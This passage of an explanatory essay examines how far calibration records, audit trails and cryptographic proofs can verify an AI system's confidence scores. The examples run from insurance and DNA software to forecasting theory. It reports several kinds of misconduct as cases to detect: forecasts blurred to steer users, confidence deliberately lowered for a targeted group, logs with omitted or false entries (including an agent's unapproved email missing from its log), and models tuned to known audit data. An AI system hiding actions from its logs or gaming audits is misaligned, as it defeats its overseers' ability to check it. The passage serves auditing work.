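The groups also have to be fairly large, and their members must be identifiable from the available data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain why by imagining an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The program may have missed something about these people, or they may have been lucky. If an auditor checks 100 groups with a 95% margin, about five will look wrong by chance even if the program is calibrated for all of them. Calibration for every possible group would require almost perfect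 predictions, since one possible group is "all the claims that the assistant got wrong".

Checking each group separately also requires a large sample from each one. With 200 water-damage answers and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is more than 6 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 8,000 answers about water damage alone.

### Marking the answers

Someone has to decide which answers in a track record count as right, and insurance has several possible standards, such as what the insurer paid or what a court ruled.

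The choice of grading rule can change the result a lot, even with simple trivia and science questions. Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match instead, accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and question set, although the models' answers and stated confidence had not changed. The stricter rule therefore made stated confidence look worse, and in one version of the test it shifted the comparison with token probability by 0.181. A company could choose the looser rule without being dishonest, but a customer who saw only the calibration error would not know that it depended on the rule.

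Mistakes in marking matter most for the best systems. If an assistant is right 98% of the time and the people who mark its answers get one in twenty wrong at random, it will appear to be right about 93% of the time. With markers like these, no number of test cases could support a claim that a system's error rate is below 0.1%, because nearly all the recorded errors would be the markers' mistakes.

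Some outcomes are never known. If the assistant tells a householder that her policy doesn't cover a leak, she may not make a claim, and then the company won't learn whether the insurer would have paid. The record therefore consists mostly of cases in which the assistant encouraged people to claim. It includes few of the cases in which the assistant wrongly told people they weren't covered, though those mistakes may have cost them thousands of pounds.

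### Whether the cases are like the user's

Next, the verifier has to accept that the test cases resemble the questions the assistant will get in use. Company staff might write clear questions about standard policies, while real customers leave out the date of the leak or paste in half a document.

Even a change in the instructions can make past results a poor guide to new answers. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that calibrated token probabilities under one prompt, but it did not carry over to another. They recommend checking confidence scores under the prompt that people will actually use. The householder can't see the instructions that the company puts before her question, so she can't tell whether they have changed since the test. Cryptographic proofs may be able to show that the company ran the calculation it describes, but someone still has to judge how similar her question is to the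 test questions.

### Which group does one case belong to?

Suppose the record is large, the marking is sound, and the test questions came from real customers. The householder's single question about her leak still belongs to many groups of questions. The assistant might be right on 90% of all questions, 70% of questions about water damage, 96% of questions about policies from her insurer, and 81% of questions about bathrooms. All four figures could be correct, and the record doesn't determine which one she should use.

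Using the narrowest group that fits her case leaves out the fewest relevant facts, but narrow groups are small. There might be only 12 past questions about leaking baths under her insurer's policies, and at 90% accuracy that gives a margin of error of about 17 points. If she keeps adding details, such as the age of the pipes and the date of the policy, she will soon have no past questions left to compare with hers. Somebody has to decide which details matter, and this takes knowledge of plumbing and insurance that calibration scores don't provide.

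For the same reason, two perfectly calibrated systems can disagree about a single case. In the example of the insurer that pays 70% of its claims, the first assistant would give the householder's leak claim a 70% chance of being paid, while the second might give it 95% or 32.5%. The householder has good reason to prefer the second assistant's figure because that assistant has the better Brier score. But if the two assistants drew on different facts and had equally good scores, she couldn't tell from their records which to believe.

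### Two DNA programs and one plastic bag

Something close to this happened in a US criminal case with two programs that interpret DNA evidence, STRmix and TrueAllele. Laboratories use such programs on samples that contain small amounts of DNA from several people. A test produces a chart of peaks that indicate which genetic variants are present, and the lowest peaks may come from real DNA or from noise. The program then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data would be if the sample contained a suspect's DNA with how probable they would be if it did not.

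Thompson (2023), in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin*, restates results from a case study he published earlier that year on a sample from a plastic bag containing drugs. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not having contributed DNA. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the comparison population.

Both programs had track records. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, cites a study of STRmix in 31 laboratories with 2,825 mixtures. TrueAllele's maker, Mark Perlin, led several studies of his program. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014), one of these studies, covered 72 criminal cases. Disagreements this large are probably unusual. According to the review, STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other.

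People connected with both programs replied to Thompson. They agreed that the programs had reached the same conclusion, since both supported excluding the suspect, and that the ratios differed because the programs had received different data. In a commentary on Thompson's study, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) report that TrueAllele used 210 peaks. STRmix used only 24, because the laboratory's settings discarded every peak below a height of 40 units.

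The first point is true, but the size of the ratio could still matter a lot. Suppose the other evidence had put the odds at 99 to 1 that the suspect's DNA was on the bag. A ratio of 24 against would leave about an 80% chance that it was there, while a ratio of 1.2 million against would leave about 1 chance in 12,000.

Perlin, Butt and Wilson reran STRmix with different cut-offs. Its ratio in favour of exclusion ranged from 3.35 with a cut-off of 90 units to 30.5 million with a cut-off of 20. At 10 units it was 4.8 million, close to TrueAllele's lowest figure. They conclude that more data gave more information. That holds for most of the range, but the run at 10 units used 54 peaks and gave a weaker result than the run at 20 units, which used 38.

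In *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) also reran STRmix, which one of them, John Buckleton, helped to develop. With a cut-off of 25 units, they got a ratio of about 125,000 in favour of exclusion if the sample contained DNA from two people, and about 20 if it contained DNA from three. They considered two people much more likely, so they put the overall figure close to the higher one.

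Thompson recommended that analysts repeat their calculations with different cut-offs and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree. They argue that the analyst would end up with a dozen numbers and no way of knowing which was right, and that the practice would encourage people to look for the result they wanted. They think calibration on samples whose contributors are known is a better test. They borrow an analogy from Charles Berger, in which two weather forecasters disagree about tomorrow. The disagreement alone doesn't help us, but it is useful to know that one of them has been right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%.

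They are right that rerunning the program can't identify the correct ratio. But it shows how much the ratio depends on a setting that the laboratory chose before it saw the bag. A court that hears only "24" or only "1.2 million" would not know this. The analyst could report that dependence and still commit to one cut-off in advance, which would prevent them from picking the result they prefer.

Berger's analogy also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is choosing the relevant record. His forecasters' records cover the same kind of forecast as tomorrow's, but a DNA program's record may be excellent for large, clean samples and poor for faint ones. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in advice that Thompson quotes, told judges to ask whether the published tests covered samples like the one in the case, including the amount and quality of the DNA and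 the number of contributors. Nobody knew for certain how many people had contributed to the DNA on the plastic bag. Anyone choosing between the records for two-person and three-person mixtures must first judge the number of contributors from the same faint peaks that the programs were supposed to interpret.

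## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the check?

The assistant that gave every claim a 70% chance of being paid was calibrated only because its insurer kept paying 70% of claims. A forecaster that adapts to past outcomes can be calibrated whatever the insurer does, without reading any of the claims.

Suppose an assistant states the chance that an insurer will pay each claim. The claims come one at a time, and the assistant learns each decision before making its next forecast. A verifier then tests how well calibrated the forecasts were.

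In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who always states the true probability will pass this calibration test in the long run. The verifier needs no knowledge of insurance and is very unlikely to fail a real expert. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass too. By choosing its figures partly at random, it can match them to the observed frequencies as closely as it likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, editors repeatedly rejected the paper because they thought the result had to be false.

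### Choosing between neighbouring figures

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. The assistant may state only certain figures, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each figure x, it keeps a running total of how many more claims the insurer paid than the figure implied:

G(x) = r(x) − x × n(x)

Here n(x) is the number of claims that the assistant put at x, and r(x) is how many of them the insurer paid. If G(x) is positive, x has been too low so far, and if G(x) is negative, x has been too high. Before each new claim, the assistant does the following:

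1. If G(x) is zero for some figure, it states that figure.
2. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring figures, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high.
3. It picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their totals.

Such a pair always exists, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low, so the sign has to change somewhere in between. Here is an example:

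| Figure | Claims | Paid | Number implied | G | Chance of stating it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 34 | 30 | +4 | 1/3 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 28 | −2 | 2/3 |

If the insurer pays the next claim, stating 70% reduces an old error (from −2 to −1.7), while stating 60% adds to one (from 4 to 4.4). If the insurer refuses, 60% is the helpful choice and 70% the harmful one. To weigh these effects, Foster and Hart multiply the old total by the new error and take the average:

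- Insurer pays: 1/3 × 4 × 0.4 + 2/3 × (−2) × 0.3 = 0.13
- Insurer refuses: 1/3 × 4 × (−0.6) + 2/3 × (−2) × (−0.7) = 0.13

The insurer's decision doesn't affect the average. The remaining 0.13 comes from the 10-point gap between the two figures, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because the assistant is repairing its past record rather than predicting anything.

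An assistant that follows a fixed rule can fail this test badly. Suppose the insurer pays a claim exactly when the assistant puts the chance of payment below 50%. Every figure is then wrong by at least 50 points. The assistant can prevent this by choosing its figures at random, provided the insurer decides each claim before seeing which figure the assistant has drawn.

The assistant needs randomness only because the test treats 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated figures. Foster and Hart show that if the test blends nearby figures together gradually, a forecaster with a fixed rule can pass, even when the insurer sees each figure before deciding the claim. The assistant could hover around 50% against the awkward insurer above, slightly under on one claim and slightly over on the next, and the insurer would pay about half the claims.

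Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the insurer. A forecaster who knew the insurer's strategy could state the true probability each time, rounded to the nearest permitted figure. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers games with finitely many moves in which the players may randomise. In such a game, a forecaster with a good reply to each of the insurer's strategies also has a single strategy that works against all of them.

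The proof also shows that after N³ claims, the forecaster can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. Keeping that error to 10 percentage points takes 1,000 claims, and keeping it to 1 point takes a million. At 20 decisions a week, a million claims would take more than 900 years, but a system could reach that number far sooner if a program marked its answers automatically. These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary data will often require fewer claims.

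### Harder tests

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a very broad class of tests can't reliably catch an ignorant forecaster. Pomatto sets out the assumptions in *Calibration and Approachability*. There is one forecaster, who knows the test, and the test reaches a verdict in finite time. Whatever process produces the outcomes, anyone who states its true probabilities has a high chance of passing, say 95%. An ignorant forecaster can then randomize its forecasts so that its chance of passing is as close to 95% as it likes, on every sequence of outcomes. The proof again uses minimax reasoning, which applies because a forecaster who knew the process, whatever it was, would be likely to pass by stating the true probabilities.

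One of Pomatto's examples asks the forecaster to beat a benchmark, such as "every claim has a 50% chance". The forecaster gives a probability for every possible sequence of ten decisions, and passes if it gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible and spread its probability over the other 1,023. It then fails only if the insurer follows the sequence it ruled out, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If the verifier required the forecaster to beat the benchmark by a wide margin, real experts would fail whenever the true chances were close to 50%.

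Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that removing the deadline doesn't help if the verifier looks only at the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. That year, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that ignore what a forecaster predicts for later periods. In *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015), a survey of this research, Olszewski points out that the forecaster needs to know the test but nothing about the process.

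### Demanding the whole theory

The verifier can ask the forecaster for a complete theory before any outcomes are known, rather than for one probability at a time. A complete theory gives the probability of the next outcome after every possible sequence of earlier outcomes. For 20 claims, that takes 1,048,575 probabilities.

The benchmark example shows that a complete theory isn't enough if the test has a deadline. Pomatto describes a test without one. The verifier uses the theory to find a number n large enough that, under the theory, there is less than a 1% chance that the first n claims are all paid and a later one is refused. If that happens, the verifier rejects the theory.

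The run is 7 claims long for a theory that puts every claim at 50%, and 44 claims long for one that puts every claim at 90%. A real expert has less than a 1% chance of being rejected. But a forecaster who picks at random between these two theories is certain to fail if the insurer pays the first 44 claims and refuses the 45th. For any finite list of theories a forecaster might pick from, some sequence of outcomes makes every theory on it fail.

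Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, proved that a test can defeat every random strategy on a set of sequences that is large in a technical sense unrelated to how likely the sequences are. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, removed this assumption and gave an explicit formula. They point out that with Dekel and Feinberg's test, nobody could work out whether even some very simple theories had failed.

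The protection is weak, though. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail, or that a theory which survives must be close to the truth. In Pomatto's example, the test never rejects either theory if the insurer refuses its first claim. Pomatto also shows that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any test that can confirm a pass after a finite amount of evidence, so a pass on a nonmanipulable test is never final. A company that used such a test could honestly say that its system had not yet been refuted, but never that it had been verified.

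The verifier can get a stronger test by assuming something about the process. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes the order of the outcomes carries no information, and constructs a forecast-by-forecast test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. But everyone who relies on the verdict also relies on that assumption, which would be wrong for an insurer that changes its rules halfway through the year.

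### Comparing forecasters

A user choosing between two assistants may only need to know which is better. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, then divide that forecaster's product by the sum of all the forecasters' products to get its score.

Suppose an insurer pays five claims out of ten. One assistant gave every claim a 60% chance of being paid, so it gave these ten results a probability of 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.0008. The other gave every claim a 10% chance, which makes the probability about 0.000006. The test scores each assistant by its share of the sum of these two probabilities, so the first gets 99%, although both were wrong if the true chance was 50%. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this is essentially the only test that meets three fairness conditions, such as ignoring who the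 forecasters are. The test also gives a reliable result within a fixed number of periods, not counting those in which the forecasters nearly agree. The two researchers show that no test can always rank the true expert higher, whatever the other forecaster does.

They also describe two earlier results that assume one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if a comparison of this kind doesn't identify the informed forecaster, the other one's forecasts are close to the truth. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If one assistant says 70% and another says 40% about the same group of claims, the insurer can't pay both 70% and 40% of them, so at least one assistant is wrong.

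Comparing assistants helps a good deal if at least one of them is competent. Otherwise, the user learns only which one is less bad. Two assistants built on the same language model may also make the same mistakes, which comparing them would not reveal.

### Paying by outcome

A verifier could also try to deter ignorant forecasters by paying a fee for forecasts and charging a penalty for mistakes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) shows that this fails if expertise consists only of what a person already knows, because any contract that every expert would accept also attracts every charlatan.

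The result changes if experts can investigate before they answer. Suppose an insurer follows one of two readings of a clause. Under one reading it pays three-quarters of claims, and under the other it refuses three-quarters. An adviser receives £350, names the outcome they think less likely ("paid" or "refused"), and owes £800 if it happens. (The probabilities are Whitmeyer and Zhang's, and the amounts are invented.)

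An adviser who thinks the two readings equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so they expect to lose £50. An expert who starts with the same opinion can spend £20 on research that identifies the right reading three times out of four. This cuts the chance of a penalty to 37.5% and turns the expected loss into an expected gain of £30. A charlatan can't do the research, so they reject the contract.

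But a charlatan who feels sure of one reading puts the chance of a penalty at 25%, so he expects to gain £150 and accepts the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and deter every charlatan. Contracts like this one deter people who recognise their own ignorance, but overconfident charlatans are probably the greater danger.

### Experts who shade their forecasts

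Expertise doesn't guarantee honest figures either. Suppose a company earns commission from builders, and householders call a builder whenever the company's assistant puts the chance of payment at 60% or more. The company knows that 50 of 100 claims have an 80% chance of payment and the other 50 have a 20% chance. If it reports these chances honestly, 50 householders call a builder.

The assistant could instead put 60% on all 50 strong claims and on 25 of the weak ones. The insurer would pay about 40 of the strong claims and 5 of the weak ones, or 60% of the 75. The assistant would still put an honest 20% on the other 25 weak claims. It would still be perfectly calibrated, but 75 householders would now call a builder.

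Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove that in the long run a calibration test allows only this kind of blurring. In their example, the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who mixes the two kinds of day and says 60% or 40% can pass, while one who exaggerates to 100% and 0% fails. Their model assumes that people believe the forecasts as long as the forecaster keeps passing, and that a forecaster who fails is penalized.

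They also prove that someone who acts on calibrated figures does at least as well in the long run as someone who always takes the best single action, such as never calling a builder. Even an ignorant forecaster can provide this guarantee if it is calibrated, but an expert's honest figures would be far more useful.

Blurring does worsen the Brier score, which would be 0.16 for the company's honest figures and 0.22 for the shaded ones. But a verifier who sees only the 0.22 can't tell whether the company is hiding something or the claims are just hard to predict.

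### What this means for AI systems

The ignorant forecaster needs feedback to pass, and a fixed model tested on new cases gets none. The company settles how the model will respond before anyone knows the outcomes, and marking the answers doesn't change the model. Foster and Vohra's theorem is therefore no reason to doubt a good result on a large random sample of the questions people ask. A model that can read a log of its past results is not fixed in this sense, even if the company never retrains it.

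The theorem is more relevant to a company that keeps adjusting its assistant's figures against a test it knows. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can replace each figure with the frequency observed so far when it used that figure. In the long run, this improves its Brier score by as much as its original calibration error had worsened it. The company may have good reason to do this, because users get better figures and the assistant still separates strong claims from weak ones. But since a randomised version of the method guarantees calibration, a low calibration error no longer shows that the system knows anything about insurance.

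A verifier can look for signs that a forecaster is passing the check without knowing anything. Foster and Hart suggest checking whether its new errors tend to offset its old ones, as they do when it hedges between neighbouring figures. The verifier can also freeze the system and test it on new cases, or score it on how well it separates good claims from bad.

Keeping the test secret may help too. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a forecaster who knows the odds of each test being used can still manipulate a forecast-by-forecast test drawn at random. But it can't manipulate every such test at once, so a company that knows nothing about the verifier's method can't be sure of passing. The users don't know the method either, so they have to trust the verifier to have chosen a good one.

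## Can audit trails and cryptographic proofs replace trust in the company?

A company that passes a fair test could switch to a cheaper model the next day, or edit its records when the householder complains. Audit trails and cryptographic proofs make such changes hard to hide, and some proofs do this without revealing the model.

### A chain of three entries

Whoever controls an ordinary log file can edit it. Suppose the company's log shows that its assistant gave three insurance claims a 92%, 71% and 85% chance of being paid. The insurer pays the second claim, and the company would like the log to show 91% for that claim instead of 71%.

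A hash function turns any text or file into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it. A toy version could multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add 17 times the new confidence figure, and keep the last three digits:

| Entry | Stated confidence | Calculation | Fingerprint |
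|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 0 × 31 + 92 × 17 = 1,564 | 564 |
| 2 | 71 | 564 × 31 + 71 × 17 = 18,691 | 691 |
| 3 | 85 | 691 × 31 + 85 × 17 = 22,866 | 866 |

If the company changes 71 to 91, the second calculation gives 031, which doesn't match the 691 in the log. If it replaces the 691 with 031, the third calculation gives 406 instead of 866. To hide the change, the company has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain then ends in 406.

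Real fingerprints are much longer, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. (In the toy version this is easy, since a figure of 1,071 in the second entry also gives 691.)

Someone outside the company still needs to have kept the 866. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes with a log of this kind. The paper acknowledges that anyone who controls both the log and the checking program can rewrite the log from any point and recalculate the rest. They can also cut it short, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. The checker therefore needs the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from an independent source.

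### Public logs

A company can provide that source by publishing the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording the public's influence on AI systems, suggests that an organisation could keep its own signed log and deposit fingerprints with an outside transparency service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts the fingerprints on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and encrypts the log entries so that a company can disclose one without disclosing the others.

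Certificate Transparency is the best-known public log in everyday use. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed public certificate logs that anyone can read. Log operators are supposed to add entries but never change or remove them. Chrome and Safari now require new publicly trusted certificates to come with receipts from such logs.

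These logs arrange their fingerprints in a tree. Software combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Checking that a log of a million certificates contains a particular one takes about 20 fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. A similar check confirms that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

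Certificate Transparency helps the bank detect false certificates, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing them. The bank knows which certificates it requested and can search the logs for any others. An AI company could give its customers similar protection by publishing fingerprints of the assistant's replies. If the householder kept her reply and a receipt, the company couldn't later claim that the assistant had told her 62%. But she could check only her own entry, and no customer would know whether the log was complete.

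### Missing and false entries

Suppose the assistant gave 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and got 850 right. If the company leaves 50 of the wrong answers out of the log, the log shows 850 right out of 950, or 89.5%, and an overconfident assistant looks calibrated. Every fingerprint in the chain would still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

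Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example about an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending emails. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log for March has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, recorded four such emails, one more than the log.

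Zhao proves that nobody could confirm the firm's claim from the agent's log alone. The March log would be the same whether the agent sent only three approved emails or also sent a fourth without approval and left it out. Any rule that uses only the log to confirm the claim in the first case would also wrongly confirm it in the second. Signatures and hash chains can't distinguish the two cases either, because they cover only the entries in the log.

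Refuting the claim takes less evidence than confirming it, which requires evidence about every email. A single email refutes the claim if it definitely came from the agent and a complete record of approvals has no approval for it. The extra email in the gateway's record doesn't refute the claim by itself, since a person may have sent it from the same account.

An intact entry may also have been false or misleading from the start. The company's software could write the name of a large model beside an answer from a small one, and the chain would preserve the false name. The model's written reasoning, even if logged exactly, may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log records that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a confirmation. The log entry may describe the chat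 accurately, but it doesn't establish that anyone gave the permission the firm's policy required.

The remedy for both problems is a second record, kept by someone else. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents, and in all of them only the software that ran the agent wrote the record. When AI models and a panel of people read records of this kind, some could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but none noticed more than half of the alterations the researchers had made. In a test from the same project that Zhao cites, the agent software's own hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

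For the insurance assistant, the second writer could be the cloud company that runs the model. Its count of requests would expose the 50 missing answers. Users would then have to trust that the two companies weren't working together, but that requires less trust than relying on the honesty of one company that keeps the only record.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, this duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing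 technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

Most systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The rules probably don't cover the householder's assistant, because the Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not explanations of home insurance policies.

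Zhao points out that Article 12 requires events to be recorded but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. Two technical standards on logging were still unfinished in September 2026. Zhao recommends that a company state four things before anyone examines its records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our confidence scores are fully logged" would fail this test. A claim that one named model produced every score shown to customers in March could pass if the company also named the records and explained how to judge them.

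The law can also punish dishonesty that a hash chain can't detect. If the EU's AI Office supervises an AI system directly, the 2026 regulation lets the Office order the company to keep data and documents and to give access to the system. A company that answers the Office's requests with incorrect or incomplete information can be fined.

### Commitments

Logs record what a system did, but an auditor may also need to know that the company hasn't changed the system since the test. Publishing the whole model would let anyone check, but most companies want to keep their models secret.

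A company makes a commitment to a model by adding a long random number to the model's file, calculating the fingerprint of the two together, and publishing that fingerprint. Nobody can recover the model from the fingerprint, and the company can't later produce a different model that matches it.

The random number is especially important for short secrets. If the company committed to a single confidence figure without a random number, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

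A cryptographic commitment fixes a specific model but doesn't show whether that model is good. It also doesn't show which model answered a particular question, because the company could commit to one model and run another.

### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the committed model. In a simple example of the idea, Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ, without telling him which is which. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped them.

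If the balls were the same colour, Anna would have to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Ben is therefore convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Proofs about AI models apply the same idea to arithmetic. Roughly, the company commits to the numbers in the model and the intermediate results of its calculation, and the verifier's program randomly checks that they are consistent. The checks would almost certainly catch a false step, and they reveal nothing about the model except that the statement being proved is true.

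*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for an insurance company that approves or refuses claims with a private model. An auditor tests the model without seeing inside it and can then sign the company's commitment to that model. For each later claim, the company sends the customer a proof that the committed model produced the decision from the customer's own data.

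A proof like this could settle two of the householder's questions about her 92%: whether it came from the named system, and whether the company computed it as described. Someone would first have to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model the company advertises. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the proof would also have to cover the random numbers. Otherwise the company could generate several replies and send her the one it liked best.

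### Confidential Guardian

A confidence score can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's owner can lower the model's confidence for a chosen group of people without changing its accuracy. In the paper's example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants, but a regulator might notice if it refused them openly. The lender instead has its model report that it is "uncertain" about them, then sends them through a long review that many will abandon.

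Proving that the model really produced each low score wouldn't expose this lender, because the scores do come from its model. But the model's answers about these applicants are right much more often than its confidence implies, which makes it badly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues therefore designed a proof of calibration, in which an auditor checks the model's confidence on a reference set without seeing the model. It works as follows:

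1. The auditor supplies the reference set, a collection of cases with known answers. The number of confidence bins and the largest acceptable error are also public.
2. The company commits to its model.
3. For each case, the company proves that the committed model produced a particular set of probabilities, which stay hidden. The answer with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence.
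4. The company proves which bin each case belongs in. For every bin, the protocol keeps three hidden totals: the number of cases, the sum of their confidence scores and the number of correct answers.
5. The company proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is within the limit in every bin.
6. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Suppose one bin holds 40 loan applications with an average confidence of 55%, and the model got 36 of them right. Its accuracy is 90%, a gap of 35 percentage points. If the limit is 10 points, the model fails however well calibrated it is in the other bins, and the auditor never sees the 55% or the 90%.

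Rabanser and colleagues tested whether calibration would expose the lowered confidence. Two tests used images: CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures, and UTKFace, a collection of faces whose ages the model had to estimate. The other two used tables of personal data, from which the model predicted whether people would repay a loan or earn more than $50,000.

| Data | Group given lower confidence | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Error in the targeted bin | Time to prove one case |
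|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 | under 333 seconds |
| UTKFace | White men | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds |
| Loans | Under-35s with low credit scores who want home-improvement loans | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Earnings | Married people in professional jobs | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |

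An auditor who measured only accuracy would have noticed nothing in any of the four tests. In the loan test, average calibration error would have been a weak warning, because it rose to only 2.9 percentage points, which many honest systems exceed. The error in the targeted bin was 11 points, which is why the protocol checks every bin separately. Detection also depends on the limit. With a limit of 10 points, the loan model would fail on its targeted bin, but the earnings model would pass with an error of about 9 points.

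The rise on CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret. Willows made up only 1% of the images, and changing the confidence on 1% of cases can move the average calibration error by at most 2 points, but it rose by almost 12. Most of the rise must therefore come from something else, such as changed confidence on other images or a larger share of willows in the reference set.

### The cost of the proof

The models for tables of personal data were small, and a laptop could produce the proofs in under a second per case, or about seven minutes for a reference set of 1,000 loan applications. Each face image took an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of communication between the company and the auditor, so 1,000 images would take almost four days and 1.27 terabytes. The image estimates combine the researchers' own measurements with those of an existing proof system.

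The face model was a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter language model has roughly 300 times as many, and it repeats its calculation for every token it writes. Rabanser and colleagues tested no language models, and they say larger models may require smaller reference sets or many computers working together. Faster computers and better proof methods will probably make the proofs faster to produce, but they won't affect the quality of the reference set.

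### Choosing and marking the reference set

The reference set has to include enough people from the affected group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these cases, the lowered confidence became much harder to detect.

A bin's average can also hide miscalibration for a small group. If the model is calibrated for 100 applicants in a bin and underconfident by 35 points about another 20, the gap for the whole bin is only about 6 points. A separate proof for each group would avoid this, if the auditor knew which groups to check.

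Someone must also supply the cases and their correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues normally give the auditor this job so that the company can't choose easy cases. They also describe a version in which the company supplies a hidden reference set. This takes less work, since the company already has suitable data, but the auditor has to trust the company to choose representative cases.

The proof takes the supplied answers as given, so it can't correct for a reference set marked by crowd workers who read policies differently from the insurer.

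A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty either. Models often become miscalibrated by accident, for example when the people they serve change, so Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as a reason to investigate. They also tested the check on models they had calibrated before lowering the confidence for the chosen group, but an auditor can't assume that a company started with a calibrated model.

### Fresh test cases

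Even a correct proof of a model's performance on a well-labeled reference set may be weak evidence of how it will perform for new customers. Luck and colleagues found that a company that knew the audit data in advance could get a model certified with over 99% accuracy on that data, even though the model was less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same source.

This gap exists because the proof, though correct, establishes the model's accuracy only on one fixed set of cases, and the customer wants to know how accurate it will be on future ones. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier proposals for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Many of the proposals didn't specify when the company would see the audit data, or allowed public data that it could have already seen.

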